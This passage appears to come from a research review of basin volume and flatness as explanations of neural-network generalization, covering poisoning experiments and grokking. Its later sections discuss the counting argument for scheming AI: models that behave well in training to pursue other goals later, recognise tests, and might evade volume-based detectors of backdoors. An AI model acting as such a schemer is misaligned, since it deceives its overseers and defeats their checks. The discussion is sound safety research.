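A smaller accuracy gap also doesn't mean that trained networks have become more typical. Pakman and colleagues found that the peak of the density sharpens as the dataset grows, so solutions away from the peak become rarer. Near the peak, the log density is roughly a parabola, and a solution d points away is rarer than a typical one by a factor of e^(κd²/2), where κ is the curvature. For the base network on MNIST, the gap shrank from 30.2 to 13.5 points, which reduces d² by a factor of about five. If κ grew more than fivefold, the networks that gradient descent finds would have become rarer among all solutions, even though their accuracy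 got closer to the typical one. The parabola is only a rough approximation that far from the peak, and the measured window doesn't extend far enough to show whether this happened.

The experiments also differ in which networks count as solutions. Pakman and colleagues accept any network that classifies every training image correctly, as Peleg and Hein did. Yang and colleagues compare networks with the same low training loss, which excludes networks that only just get the training examples right. Those networks may generalize worse, so excluding them could make Yang and colleagues' typical networks look better whatever the amount of data.

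Binary weights are another difference. A binary network can't reach a very low loss by making its weights larger, as a continuous network can, and training it requires a special method. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that binary networks of this size differ from typical networks and say that they don't aim to model modern large-scale training. A better test of their explanation would be to run Yang and colleagues' method on the same continuous network with 30, 300 and several thousand examples, comparing typical and trained networks at equal loss for each number of examples.

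The effect of width isn't settled either. Random solutions in the wider binary network were more accurate than in the base network in five of six cases, and 0.1 points less accurate in the other, whereas Peleg and Hein had found almost no benefit from width. But at 600 images, SGD gained more from width than random solutions did on both datasets. This result and the weaker high-entropy advantage in Yang and colleagues' wide networks make it risky to assume that typical solutions would match trained ones in the much wider networks used in practice.

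### Volume or simplicity?

The results for the three arithmetic rules illustrate Pakman and colleagues' objection that volume can't be the basic explanation of generalization. The architecture and the amount of training data were the same for all three, but typical low-loss networks generalized on x + y and failed on x³ + xy² + y. So how much of the low-loss region consists of networks that generalize depends on the rule that generated the data.

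Whether most low-loss solutions generalize even depends on the answers outside the training set. Suppose a researcher keeps the training examples for x + y but changes the correct answers for all the test pairs. The low-loss region stays the same, but nearly all of it now counts as generalizing badly. This is why Pakman and colleagues call volume ill-defined as a foundation for explaining generalization. They argue that once the test data are fixed, it is a tautology to say that a random solution generalizes because most solutions do.

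Simplicity bias doesn't have this problem, because the architecture and the distribution of the weights determine how likely each function is before anyone chooses the data. The probability of a function falls roughly exponentially as its description gets longer, so typical solutions generalize if the true rule is among the simplest that fit the training data, as x + y seems to be for the transformer. Pakman and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers weakened random networks' bias toward simple functions, and the networks generalized worse.

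Simplicity bias better explains why good solutions can fill so much weight space, but it needs a definition of "simple" that fits the architecture. A rule that is short to write down, like x³ + xy² + y, can still be hard for a network to learn. Simplicity bias alone also doesn't predict that random solutions will score 75.0% where gradient descent scores 88.5%, so measurements are still necessary. The gap between those scores contradicts the claim that training finds typical solutions, so the claim is not a tautology.

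## Do larger measured volumes go with better generalization?

Larger measured volumes go with better generalization in some comparisons and worse in others, depending on what made the networks different. Networks deliberately trained to fail on new data have smaller basins than normal networks. But networks trained on more data also have smaller basins, and they generalize far better.

### Poisoned networks

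Ordinary training rarely produces a network that fits its training data but fails on new data, so Huang and colleagues had to make such networks on purpose. They trained them on a poisoned loss:

(1 − β) × (average of −ln p over the training data) + β × (average of −ln(1 − p) over the poison data).

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The poison data are extra examples from the same source as the training data, and the poison factor β is the share of each batch that comes from them. The first average is the usual loss. The second rewards wrong answers, since −ln(1 − p) is 2.30 when p = 0.9 but only 0.105 when p = 0.1. A network with enough weights can bring both averages close to zero.

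Huang and colleagues used this loss on the swiss roll and on SVHN, the dataset of house numbers. On SVHN, a poisoned network scored 28.2% and a normal one 97.1%. As they raised the poison factor, test accuracy fell and the basins shrank. They measured the gap of more than 10,000 orders of magnitude between good and bad basins on the SVHN networks, using 3,000 random directions and a cutoff of 0.1. These results come from ten training runs on the swiss roll and four on SVHN.

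A small difference in width is enough to produce such a large gap in volume. Huang and colleagues call the SVHN network a ResNet-18 but don't say how many weights it has. The network they call ResNet-18 in their CIFAR-10 experiment has 269,722. If they used the same one for SVHN, the good basins were only about 9% wider on average, because 1.089 to the power 269,722 is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If they used the standard ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, the good basins were only 0.2% wider.

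They explain the link through the decision boundary, the line where a network's answer switches from one class to another. Changing the network's weights moves this boundary. In the normal swiss roll network, the boundary is far from the training points. In the poisoned network, many training points sit in small regions surrounded by the other class, so a slight shift of the boundary misclassifies them. A network whose boundary is far from the training points should also classify new points near them correctly.

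This only helps if the correct boundary can lie far from the data points. Huang and colleagues tested a task with red and blue points arranged in rings, where a circle separates the two classes. With a wide gap between the inner rings, the network learned the circle. When they narrowed the gap, so that the circle would have passed very close to many points, the network separated out individual red points and kept its boundary far from the more numerous blue ones. The circle was still a solution, but it was sharp, and training didn't find it.

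Fan and colleagues poisoned networks by adding wrongly labelled images to a training set of 6,000 images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Adding wrongly labelled images equal to about 3% of the original set was enough to make the basins noticeably smaller. A few CIFAR-10 runs with small doses didn't show the effect, and they attribute these exceptions to the networks' low test accuracy and to measurement error.

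### The poisoned network starts out larger

Scherlis and Belrose predicted that, among networks with low training loss, those that generalize better would have larger KL volumes. They tested this by training a normal and a poisoned version of the ConvNeXt classifier on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller volume than the normal one, with or without the preconditioner.

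For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around step 30,000, when the losses on the validation images and the poison images diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose think that the poison at first only slowed learning. The poisoned network had a higher loss on the training, validation and poison data, and a network that has learned less tends to have a larger volume. Later, the poisoned network began to overfit and its volume dropped.

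This agrees with their prediction, which covers only networks with low training loss. But at step 20,000 the poisoned network had the larger measured volume, so someone who assumed that larger was better would have chosen it.

Scherlis and Belrose also found the final difference in volume when they measured it on the clean training images, even though the two networks behave almost identically on those images.

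### Does poisoning only show that extra constraints cost volume?

A poisoned network must fit the training data and also give wrong answers to the poison data, so it has to satisfy more constraints than a normal network. Its basin might be small because of these extra constraints, whether or not they harm generalization. The volume measurements leave out the poison data, so the basin isn't smaller by definition. But training has still moved the weights to a place where both sets of constraints hold, and the network may tolerate less change to its weights there.

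The natural control is to add the same small amount of correctly labelled data. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that this also shrinks the basin, but much less than adding mislabelled data does. So extra constraints reduce the volume, and they reduce it more when they contradict the pattern in the data.

A simple count suggests why. As in Guess and Check with random labels, the probability of matching 10,000 labels from ten classes by chance is 10^-10,000. A function that recognises digits gets nearly all of them right because of one shared pattern, so random weights only have to produce that pattern. A poisoned network can't rely on the pattern, because it would then also classify the poison data correctly, so it has to fit the training labels more or less one by one. This count estimates the total probability over weight space, and the volume of a single basin need not follow it exactly.

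Poisoning is therefore good evidence that memorizing a dataset requires more precise weights than learning its pattern. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which aren't trained to give wrong answers. It also can't show that bad solutions are rare overall, because it doesn't measure how many basins they have.

### Training on more data

Fan and colleagues also compared networks trained on different amounts of correct data. On MNIST, for example, they trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 images and measured each network's basin on the same 60 images. All the networks fit those 60 images, so training on those images alone could in principle have produced any of them.

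The network trained on only 60 images had the largest basin and the worst test accuracy, 67.5%. The one trained on all 60,000 images had a much smaller basin and a test accuracy of 97.7%. Among solutions to the small dataset, larger volume therefore went with worse generalization. The result was similar on CIFAR-10. As discussed earlier, a few lucky directions are unlikely to explain this, but a difference in the shape of the basins could.

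Fan and colleagues treat this as evidence for the idea that training finds large basins and against the idea that flat minima generalize better. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, the network trained on a given dataset had a larger basin on that dataset than networks trained on more data. Better solutions existed, but their basins were smaller and training did not find them. In this account, more data help because the new images raise the loss of the small-data networks above the cutoff. This eliminates the large basins that generalize poorly, and a basin that was relatively small becomes the largest one left. This fits with Pakman and colleagues' finding that random solutions generalize poorly with 30 images and much better with 600.

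The margin explanation can account for the reversal too. With 60 training images, a network can keep its decision boundary far from all of them. With 60,000, the boundary has to pass between similar images from different classes, so it probably runs closer to some of the original 60.

### The power law and its exceptions

Fan and colleagues' power law for MNIST also holds on the other image datasets when each network is measured on its own training set. With D training examples, the longest sampled radius is roughly proportional to Dᵅ, and the exponent α depends on the dataset and the architecture as well as on the settings:

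| Dataset and network | α | Test accuracy with all the data | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 97.7% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 52.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 75.5% | 23.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 88.2% | 63.9% |

Training the fully connected network on a thousand times as much MNIST data shortens the longest radius to about 28% of its original length. Convolutional networks, whose design suits images, lose less volume as data increase. Fan and colleagues suggest that a small dataset already gives these networks a loss landscape similar to the one from unlimited data, so adding more data changes it less.

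They also note that networks that do better with little data tend to have exponents closer to zero. This is true within MNIST and within CIFAR-10, but not across datasets. Fashion-MNIST has the steepest exponent in the table, although its accuracy with little data is far higher than CIFAR-10's. The paper's longer table gives SVHN exactly the same exponent and accuracies as Fashion-MNIST, which is probably a copying error.

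The pattern did not hold on the swiss roll or on arithmetic modulo 97. With enough training data, the trained network sometimes had a smaller basin than networks trained on even more data. Larger basins did go with better generalization here, but training had not found the largest one.

Fan and colleagues reply that training could still favour small basins if there are many of them. They also point out that volumes on these tasks varied about as much between random seeds as between amounts of data. The first point is logically sound, but they didn't count the basins, and without a count the same argument could explain away any case in which training finds a small basin. The measured volumes are also lower bounds, and the two are close enough that one could look larger only because its bound is closer to the true volume.

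Adding training data can enlarge a basin, because the loss is an average. Suppose a change to the weights raises the loss on one unusual example to 0.5 and leaves the others at zero. With four examples, the average is 0.125, which is above a cutoff of 0.1. With ten, it is 0.05, so the changed network is inside the basin. Fan and colleagues saw volumes grow in this way when they added more images of the most common classes to an unbalanced version of MNIST. Volumes shrank with more data in nearly every other experiment.

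### Optimizer, batch size and random seed

Earlier research found that small batches lead to flatter minima and better test accuracy than large ones. Fan and colleagues reproduced this on MNIST using basin volume. They fixed the number of training examples, used ten random seeds, and found that larger batches gave smaller basins and lower test accuracy. They think the extra noise from small batches pushes the weights into larger basins.

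They found the same relationship with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. SAM found larger basins and reached higher test accuracy than AdamW, their usual optimizer. The improvement in accuracy was largest on the swiss roll with little data. On MNIST, accuracy rose only from 97.7% to 97.8% with all the data and from 67.5% to 67.8% with 60 images.

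Their results for ordinary SGD don't fit this pattern. SGD generally found smaller basins than AdamW on MNIST, but its test accuracy was higher, at 97.9% with all the data and 68.1% with 60 images. These differences are small, but so are those for SAM on the same dataset. Switching optimizers therefore doesn't reliably change volume and accuracy in the same direction.

The cleanest comparison changes only the random starting weights. Fan and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of four fixed datasets, two from MNIST (1,000 and 11,000 examples) and two from the swiss roll (50 and 800 examples). The relationship between volume and test accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data. It tended to be stronger when the networks differed more in volume and accuracy. A practical measure would be most useful in this situation, because nothing else distinguishes the networks,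 but volume gives only weak guidance.

When Fan and colleagues added unseen images to the measurement, networks with higher test accuracy generally had slightly larger volumes, and the trend became clearer as they added more images. This relationship is partly built into the measurement, because a network with a lower loss on unseen images starts further below the cutoff, so its loss can rise more before reaching it. Measuring the loss on those images directly would be simpler.

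### Volume shrinks while networks learn

Volume usually falls as a network improves during training. For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose found that it dropped rapidly early in training and then declined smoothly. They had expected this, since a network that has learned more about language should take more bits to describe. An early checkpoint has a larger basin than a late one but is much worse at predicting text.

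This comparison may be unfair because the early checkpoint hasn't finished learning its training data. Grokking avoids this problem because the training loss is already low when the network memorizes. Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on about a third of the examples from modular arithmetic. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose and the volume shrank, both by a large amount. The volume shrank steadily, even while test accuracy was flat. It also shrank when they trained on 30% or 31% of the examples.

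Fan and colleagues found that during grokking, the network moved from a larger basin to a smaller one that generalizes. The volume hypothesis had suggested the opposite order, in which training might first fall into one of many small basins that generalize poorly, wander at low loss, and eventually settle in a rare large basin that generalizes well. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network is simple without being flat, and cite research in which the complexity of networks, measured by compression, fell during grokking.

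This seems to conflict with the density-of-states result that typical low-loss networks generalize on some modular arithmetic tasks. Both can be true if the basins of networks that generalize are smaller but far more numerous. The experiments also used different architectures and measures, so they may not be comparable. Fan and colleagues measured radii relative to the length of each filter, so changes in those lengths during the extra epochs could explain some of the shrinkage.

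Long training doesn't always have this effect. On MNIST, training for many more epochs changed the volumes only slightly and made almost no difference to test accuracy.

### What studies of flatness add

Many more studies have compared generalization with flatness than with volume. They are relevant because the simple volume estimate is close to being a measure of flatness itself. If a basin is quadratic, the radius in a typical direction is about

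√(2cn/T),

where c is the gap between the anchor's loss and the cutoff, n is the number of weights, and T is the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues). The trace is a common measure of sharpness, and doubling it divides the typical estimate by 2^(n/2). The approximation is worse if a few steep directions dominate the trace.

The true volume depends on the product of the eigenvalues. A basin with eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1 has the same trace as one with eigenvalues of 1 and 1, but 2.3 times the area. Evidence about flatness therefore bears more directly on measured volumes than on true ones.

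*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* tested flatness with a method much like poisoning, adding up to as many wrongly labelled examples as correctly labelled ones to two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. With plain SGD, flatter networks tended to have higher test accuracy, though the points were widely scattered. With Adam, or with an optimizer designed to find flat regions, the correlation could break down even though test accuracy hardly changed.

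A global measure did much better. The researchers estimated the probability that random weights would produce the same labels as the trained network, counting matching weights anywhere in weight space. The logarithm of this probability correlated closely with test accuracy for all the optimizers. This consistency across optimizers is partly built in, because the estimate depends only on the predicted labels and not on the weights the optimizer reached. The estimate also assumes infinitely wide networks, because it came from a Gaussian process. Still, the result suggests that the total volume of a function can predict generalization when the flatness around one anchor doesn't.

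In another experiment, the researchers continued training a network for 1,000 epochs after it had fitted all its training data. Its sharpness kept falling, but the estimated probability of its function stayed the same. A likely reason is that the network grew more confident, which can make the loss much flatter without changing any of the network's answers. For two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives its answer. This is 0.09 when p is 90% but about 0.001 when p is 99.9%.

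### Larger models and different training methods

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested larger networks. They mostly used adaptive sharpness, which changes each weight in proportion to its size, so rescaling layers doesn't affect it. They compared sharpness with test error using a rank correlation, which is 1 if sharper networks always have higher error, 0 if there is no relationship, and −1 if sharper networks always have lower error.

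- For 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- For 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, sharpness didn't predict error on ImageNet. On images of a different kind, such as sketches, the sharper networks did better.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one set of unusual sentences, their errors ranged from about 45% to 95%.

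The researchers also trained 200 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, a setup closer to that of earlier studies. Among networks trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter ones had lower test error. Across all the networks, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another, which means the first orders about 65% of pairs of networks correctly and the second about 32%.

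Sharpness seemed to correlate more strongly with the learning rate (the size of the training steps) than with generalization. Larger learning rates generally gave flatter networks. Large steps can help when training from scratch, but they can also damage what a pretrained model has already learned, which may be why the flatter versions of CLIP did worse on unusual images.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also show, in a very simple model, that the right measure of flatness depends on the data. Each coefficient in the model is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value. For coefficients of (3, 0, 0, 0), both are 3. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the average-case sharpness is 4 and the worst-case sharpness is 1, so the first solution is flatter by the average-case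 measure and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The average-case measure suits data in which only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure suits data in which many do.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, separated sharpness from memorization more directly. They trained small networks to distinguish points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. When they randomized some of the labels, the networks became much sharper and generally did worse on test data, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They then kept all the labels correct and moved the circles closer together. Every network still scored 100% on both training and test data, but they became sharper as the gap narrowed. A sharp minimum can therefore reflect a task that needs a precise boundary. Random labels increased sharpness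 much more, so extreme sharpness may still be a useful warning sign when comparing networks trained on the same task.

They also compared ordinary image classifiers with versions that started from the same initial weights but used weight decay, data augmentation or SAM. These methods often made the networks sharper while improving their test accuracy. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that SAM produced larger basins. The two studies used different measures, tasks and architectures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Confidence could be part of the explanation, because a network trained without regularization can reach a lower training loss, which by itself can make the network look flatter.

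Researchers continue to propose measures that might work better. *Rényi Sharpness (2025)*, for example, claims in its subtitle that its measure correlates strongly with generalization. *Flatness and Generalization (2026)* describes the experimental evidence as mixed: correlations were strong in some large studies but limited to particular architectures and datasets in others. If Andriushchenko and colleagues are right that the best measure depends on the data, a new measure would need testing on many kinds of task before anyone could rely on it.

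### When does volume rank networks correctly?

Volume most reliably predicts which of two networks generalizes better when they have the same architecture, fit the same data equally well, and differ because one has memorized labels that the other predicts from a pattern. Poisoning creates this difference. Volume also often ranks networks correctly when they differ in batch size, but it is less consistent when they differ in optimizer or random seed.

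The better network tends to have the smaller volume when it has learned more. The minimum description length principle partly explains this, because it counts the bits for both the weights and the data, while volume reflects only the bits for the weights. Suppose an early checkpoint needs 1,000 bits for its weights and 5,000 for the data, while a later one needs 3,000 and 500. The later checkpoint has a smaller volume, but its total description is shorter, at 3,500 bits instead of 6,000. Pythia can therefore improve while its volume shrinks.

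In Fan and colleagues' experiment with 60 images, the principle favors the network that generalizes worst. That network has the largest basin and, because all the networks fit the 60 images, the shortest total description. The better networks contain information from thousands of other images. This information makes their descriptions longer, but its benefit doesn't show up in a measurement on only 60 images.

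Grokking is harder to explain, because the network sees no new data and its training loss barely changes. If the measured shrinkage reflects the true volume, the network that generalizes better has the smaller basin, even with the same data, architecture and loss. The network's function may get simpler while the basin around the particular weights that implement it gets narrower. A local volume would then be a poor measure of simplicity, and only the function's total volume could show whether simpler functions take up more of weight space.

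## Could basin volume show which objective a network has learned?

Basin volume can't currently show which objective a network has learned. In principle it could predict which objective training will produce, but researchers would have to measure all the weight space that belongs to each objective, and far more accurately than they can now. Local volume may be more useful as a warning sign that a network is more complex than its visible behaviour requires.

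Two objectives can lead to identical behaviour in training. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes a game-playing network whose developers wanted it to collect a gold coin. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, and the network learned to go right instead. In another example, networks learn to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. Colour and shape both predict the label perfectly, but the networks consistently learn to use colour.

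Volume might explain such preferences through an argument with three steps:

1. Several objectives fit the training data equally well.
2. Training produces each of them roughly in proportion to the weight space it fills.
3. The objective that fills the most weight space is therefore the most likely result.

Few people dispute that several objectives can fit the same data. They disagree about whether training is more likely to find objectives that occupy more of weight space, and about which objectives occupy the most.

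### Counting schemers

Some AI safety researchers have used similar reasoning to predict scheming. A scheming model behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue a different objective later. During training it behaves just like a model with the objective its developers intended, so the training data can't separate the two.

Hubinger considered two pictures of training. In the first, the result depends heavily on the order in which a network acquires its abilities. In the second, similar training runs all converge on the same simple solution, and the question is how many bits of a network must take particular values to produce each kind of model. He leaned slightly towards the second, partly because Mingard and colleagues had found that SGD resembles random sampling.

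If training converges in this way, he argues, schemers have an advantage. Every capable model needs the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so models differ mainly in how they represent their objective. A model that directly pursues its developers' objective must contain a full description of that objective, which may be long. A schemer can have almost any long-term objective, such as collecting gold coins or stamps, because any such objective gives it a reason to behave well for now. So there are many more possible schemers, and the simplest needs only a very short description of its objective.

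Carlsmith sets out the counting argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. On this argument, schemers can get high reward with a wide range of goals, while models that don't scheme need fairly specific ones. Since there are "more" schemers, we should expect SGD to select one, other things being equal. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

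### Counting goals or counting weights?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. Training on 992 pairs still leaves about 10^430,096,561 assignments that fit the data, and almost all of them give the wrong sum for nearly every other pair. If training were equally likely to pick any of these assignments, it would practically never produce a network that can add, but networks trained on this task do generalize.

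Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely unless there is a reason to favour some. Its results depend on how you divide the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", for example, gives every event a probability of 50%. They conclude that counting goals provides no evidence for scheming, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

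Measuring volume avoids this problem because the initialization distribution gives every region of weight space a definite probability, no matter how the space is divided, whereas a list of possible goals comes with no probabilities.

In the discussion that followed, Hubinger answered that he had always meant to count the ways of implementing a model, not the functions it could compute. Memorization has no automatic advantage under this count, because a simple function has an enormous number of implementations. A program that draws a straight line still draws the same line after someone adds any number of useless instructions. Belrose responded that it is then an empirical question whether more weight settings correspond to scheming than to honest behaviour.

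A toy example supports both. Suppose a network consists of 20 random bits, and a model with the intended objective needs 12 of them to have particular values. The probability of drawing such a model is 1 in 4,096. Suppose also that a schemer needs only five particular bits for the instruction "behave well now and pursue this goal later", and the network treats whatever bits come next as the goal. The probability of drawing a schemer is then 1 in 32, which is 128 times as high. But if the machinery for scheming takes 15 bits, the probability falls to 1 in 32,768, an eighth of that for the intended objective. The remaining five bits still allow the schemer 32 possible goals, compared with one intended objective, so counting goals would wrongly suggest that a schemer is more likely.

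Nobody knows how many bits scheming would take in a real network. Belrose and Pope expect it to take many, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Hubinger argues that the schemer's extra reasoning uses more computation each time the model runs but adds few bits to the description of its weights. Carlsmith allows that the reasoning could also make the algorithm itself more complicated.

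Volume would at least make this dispute more precise. Carlsmith complains that discussions of whether schemers are "simpler" are often vague about what the word means. Hubinger uses it to mean the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm. Belrose, who later developed the local volume method with Scherlis, would be "shocked" if networks' bias towards simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, which is also a measure of program length. The negative logarithm of a region's probability measures simplicity in bits and doesn't depend on the choice of programming language. Short programs do tend to fill more weight space in the 16-input example from Mingard's work, but that example is very different from the goals of a language model.

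### What a measurement would have to deliver

To predict an objective from volume, researchers would need:

- the total volume of all the basins whose networks have that objective;
- errors smaller than the difference between the objectives;
- evidence that the optimizer's own preferences are too weak to reverse that difference;
- a way to tell the objectives apart, although they agree on the training data.

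A local volume can't give the total volume for an objective, because it covers only one star domain around one anchor. If schemers can have many different goals, they probably also have many different basins, and measuring one basin of each kind would miss the variety that the counting argument is about. Density-of-states methods come closer, because a Wang-Landau walk could sort networks by how well they match each objective instead of by test accuracy, and would then count basins of every kind. But these walks took weeks even for Pakman and colleagues' small binary networks, so they are far from feasible for language models.

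The accuracy required depends on how strongly weight space favours one objective. Hubinger describes the task of avoiding deception as being some number of bits "underwater", and says it matters a lot whether that number is 10 or 10,000. He doesn't know which is closer. The table shows what each gap would mean for two basins in a network the size of Pythia 31M:

| Gap in bits | Ratio of volumes | Difference in average width | Gap as a share of the whole log-volume estimate |
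|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00002% | 1 part in 120 million |
| 10,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰ | 0.02% | 1 part in 120,000 |

Scherlis and Belrose expect the simple estimate to fall short by millions of orders of magnitude, so the error would hide even a 10,000-bit gap between two basins unless most of it cancelled. If both networks share the same knowledge and planning ability, as Hubinger assumes, some of the error would probably cancel, but the remainder would have to be thousands of times smaller than the total for the gap to be visible. Estimating the ratio of the two volumes directly, as the Wang-Landau algorithm does, would be better than subtracting one huge number from another.

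Even an exact volume ratio predicts which objective a network will learn only if the density ratio, which captures the optimizer's bias, doesn't outweigh it. A 10-bit gap in volume is easy to reverse, since the density would only have to be more than 1,024 times higher in the smaller region. Peleg and Hein's experiments suggest that SGD's bias does outweigh volume on small image tasks.

Hubinger's evidence for strong path dependence includes versions of the language model BERT that were fine-tuned on the same data and generalized very differently. Carlsmith points out that such differences are compatible with random sampling, because a random sampler also returns different networks on different draws. He still guesses that the path does matter. To settle this, researchers would have to compare how often training produces each outcome with that outcome's volume.

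Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network rather than from random weights. If a model acquires its objective during fine-tuning, the relevant probability is that of reaching the objective from the pretrained network. The basin's volume under the original initialization distribution could be a poor guide to that probability, because most of the volume may lie in parts of weight space that fine-tuning never reaches.

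Telling the objectives apart may be the hardest requirement. If the networks give the same probabilities on the training data, neither a loss cutoff nor a KL cutoff measured on that data can distinguish their objectives. Researchers need inputs on which the objectives lead to different behaviour, such as a level with the coin in the middle or a blue object with the red objects' shape.

For a schemer, such an input would be a situation in which it thinks it can safely misbehave. Hubinger expects that fake opportunities to misbehave will sometimes expose early schemers, but that more capable models will learn to recognise the tests. If researchers had a test that reliably identified schemers, they could apply it to the trained network. Volume would then be useful mainly for predicting the results of future training runs.

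The boundary between one objective and another is also unclear. Belrose and Pope discuss an old philosophical puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Both descriptions fit its behaviour as long as nearly all the black dots around it are flies. In their view, goals only summarize behaviour, so there need not be a precise fact about which goal the frog has. If so, the volume of an objective depends on which test inputs the researcher includes and how many mistakes the definition allows. These choices are manageable for two simple rules, but much harder for an objective like "be helpful".

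If developers have inputs on which two objectives call for different behavior, they can train on those inputs and may not need to predict which objective the network will learn. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's post, later work on the coin game showed that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to teach the network to collect it. Predicting the objective from volume would be most useful when developers can't create such inputs, which is also when the volume is hardest to measure.

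### A feasible test

Researchers could test the argument on a very small network that takes seven yes-or-no features, which gives 128 possible inputs. One candidate rule copies the first feature, and the other takes a majority vote of the second, third and fourth. The rules agree on 64 inputs and disagree on the other 64. Researchers would train the network on 16 of the inputs where the rules agree, then test it on the 64 where they disagree to see which rule it had learned.

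The experiment would have four parts:

1. Draw random weights from the initialization distribution until a few thousand networks fit the training set. Count how many follow each rule on at least 90% of the disagreements, and how many follow neither.
2. Train a few thousand networks from new draws of the same distribution, and count them in the same way.
3. Measure the local volumes around several networks of each kind.
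4. Repeat everything with other pairs of rules, training sets and optimizers.

The random draws in the first part measure the total volume of each rule without using star domains. Random draws are practical here because the network is small and has only 16 examples to fit. With many more examples, a Wang-Landau walk would have to replace them. More examples may be necessary if most networks that fit 16 examples follow neither rule.

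Suppose the copying rule has 100 times the volume of the majority rule. Training could then give several results:

| Odds of copying after training | Factor by which the optimizer favours the majority rule | Does volume predict the likelier rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 10 to 1 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 to 10 | 1,000 | No |

Correctly predicting the more likely rule for a single pair wouldn't prove much, since a coin flip would be right half the time. Coin flips would get ten out of ten pairs right only once in 1,024 attempts. The two rules in each pair also need to be close enough in volume that training sometimes produces each of them. If one rule never appears in a few thousand runs, the experiment gives only a limit on the optimizer's contribution.

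The random and trained networks would also need to have similar training losses, as in Peleg and Hein's comparison, because a lower loss alone could change which rule a network follows.

The local volumes in the third part would test the method researchers use on larger networks. If the total volumes predicted the outcome but the local volumes didn't, the argument could be sound even though current measurements can't support it. If neither did, the optimizer would be the more likely explanation of what networks learn on these tasks.

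Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with a Gaussian process is a close precedent, but it did not compare two rules chosen in advance or measure volume directly. Huang and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Scherlis and Belrose measured volumes directly, but they compared networks by how well they generalize, not by which of two rules that fit the data equally well they follow.

*Patterning* (2026) uses singular learning theory, in which the local learning coefficient λ determines which of several algorithms with the same loss the Bayesian posterior favours. The approximation V ≈ cε^λ shows how strong this preference can be. With 10,000 training examples, the relevant cutoff ε is roughly 1/10,000. If one algorithm's coefficient is 10 lower than another's, its volume is 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, times larger, provided the constants c are equal. But the theory describes the posterior, so it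 predicts the result of training only to the extent that training behaves like Bayesian sampling.

### Local volume as a detector

Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more modest use for local volume: detecting hidden behaviour in a trained network. Their evidence is that the poisoned ConvNeXt had a smaller local volume even when measured on clean training images. They consider this the best test of their method as a practical tool, because the person checking the network wouldn't need the poison data or know what the network does wrong.

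This is possible because two networks can give the same answers at their anchors but tolerate different amounts of change to their weights.

A small volume shows that a network is complex, but not what the complexity is for. A network could have a smaller volume because it memorized labels, contains a backdoor, or learned from more data, as in Fan and colleagues' experiments. Volume alone can't distinguish between these causes, and two networks with different objectives could have the same volume.

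The detector also needs something to compare the network with. Scherlis and Belrose had a normal ConvNeXt with the same architecture, trained in a similar way. A developer who suspects a large language model of hiding something usually has no comparable clean model. Even with one, the result depends on when in training the volumes are compared, because the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training.

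Poisoning also changes a network much more than most hidden behaviour would, since a backdoored network might behave differently only when its input contains a rare phrase. If storing that behaviour took 10,000 bits in a network like Pythia 31M, the detector would need the accuracy given in the table above.

If Hubinger is right that schemers are simpler than models with the intended objective, they should fill more weight space. A detector that looks for unusually small volumes could then miss schemers, or even rate them as safer than models with the intended objective. His argument is about total volume, so it doesn't determine the size of any particular basin. But anyone using local volume to look for schemers has to assume that scheming makes a network more complex, which is disputed.

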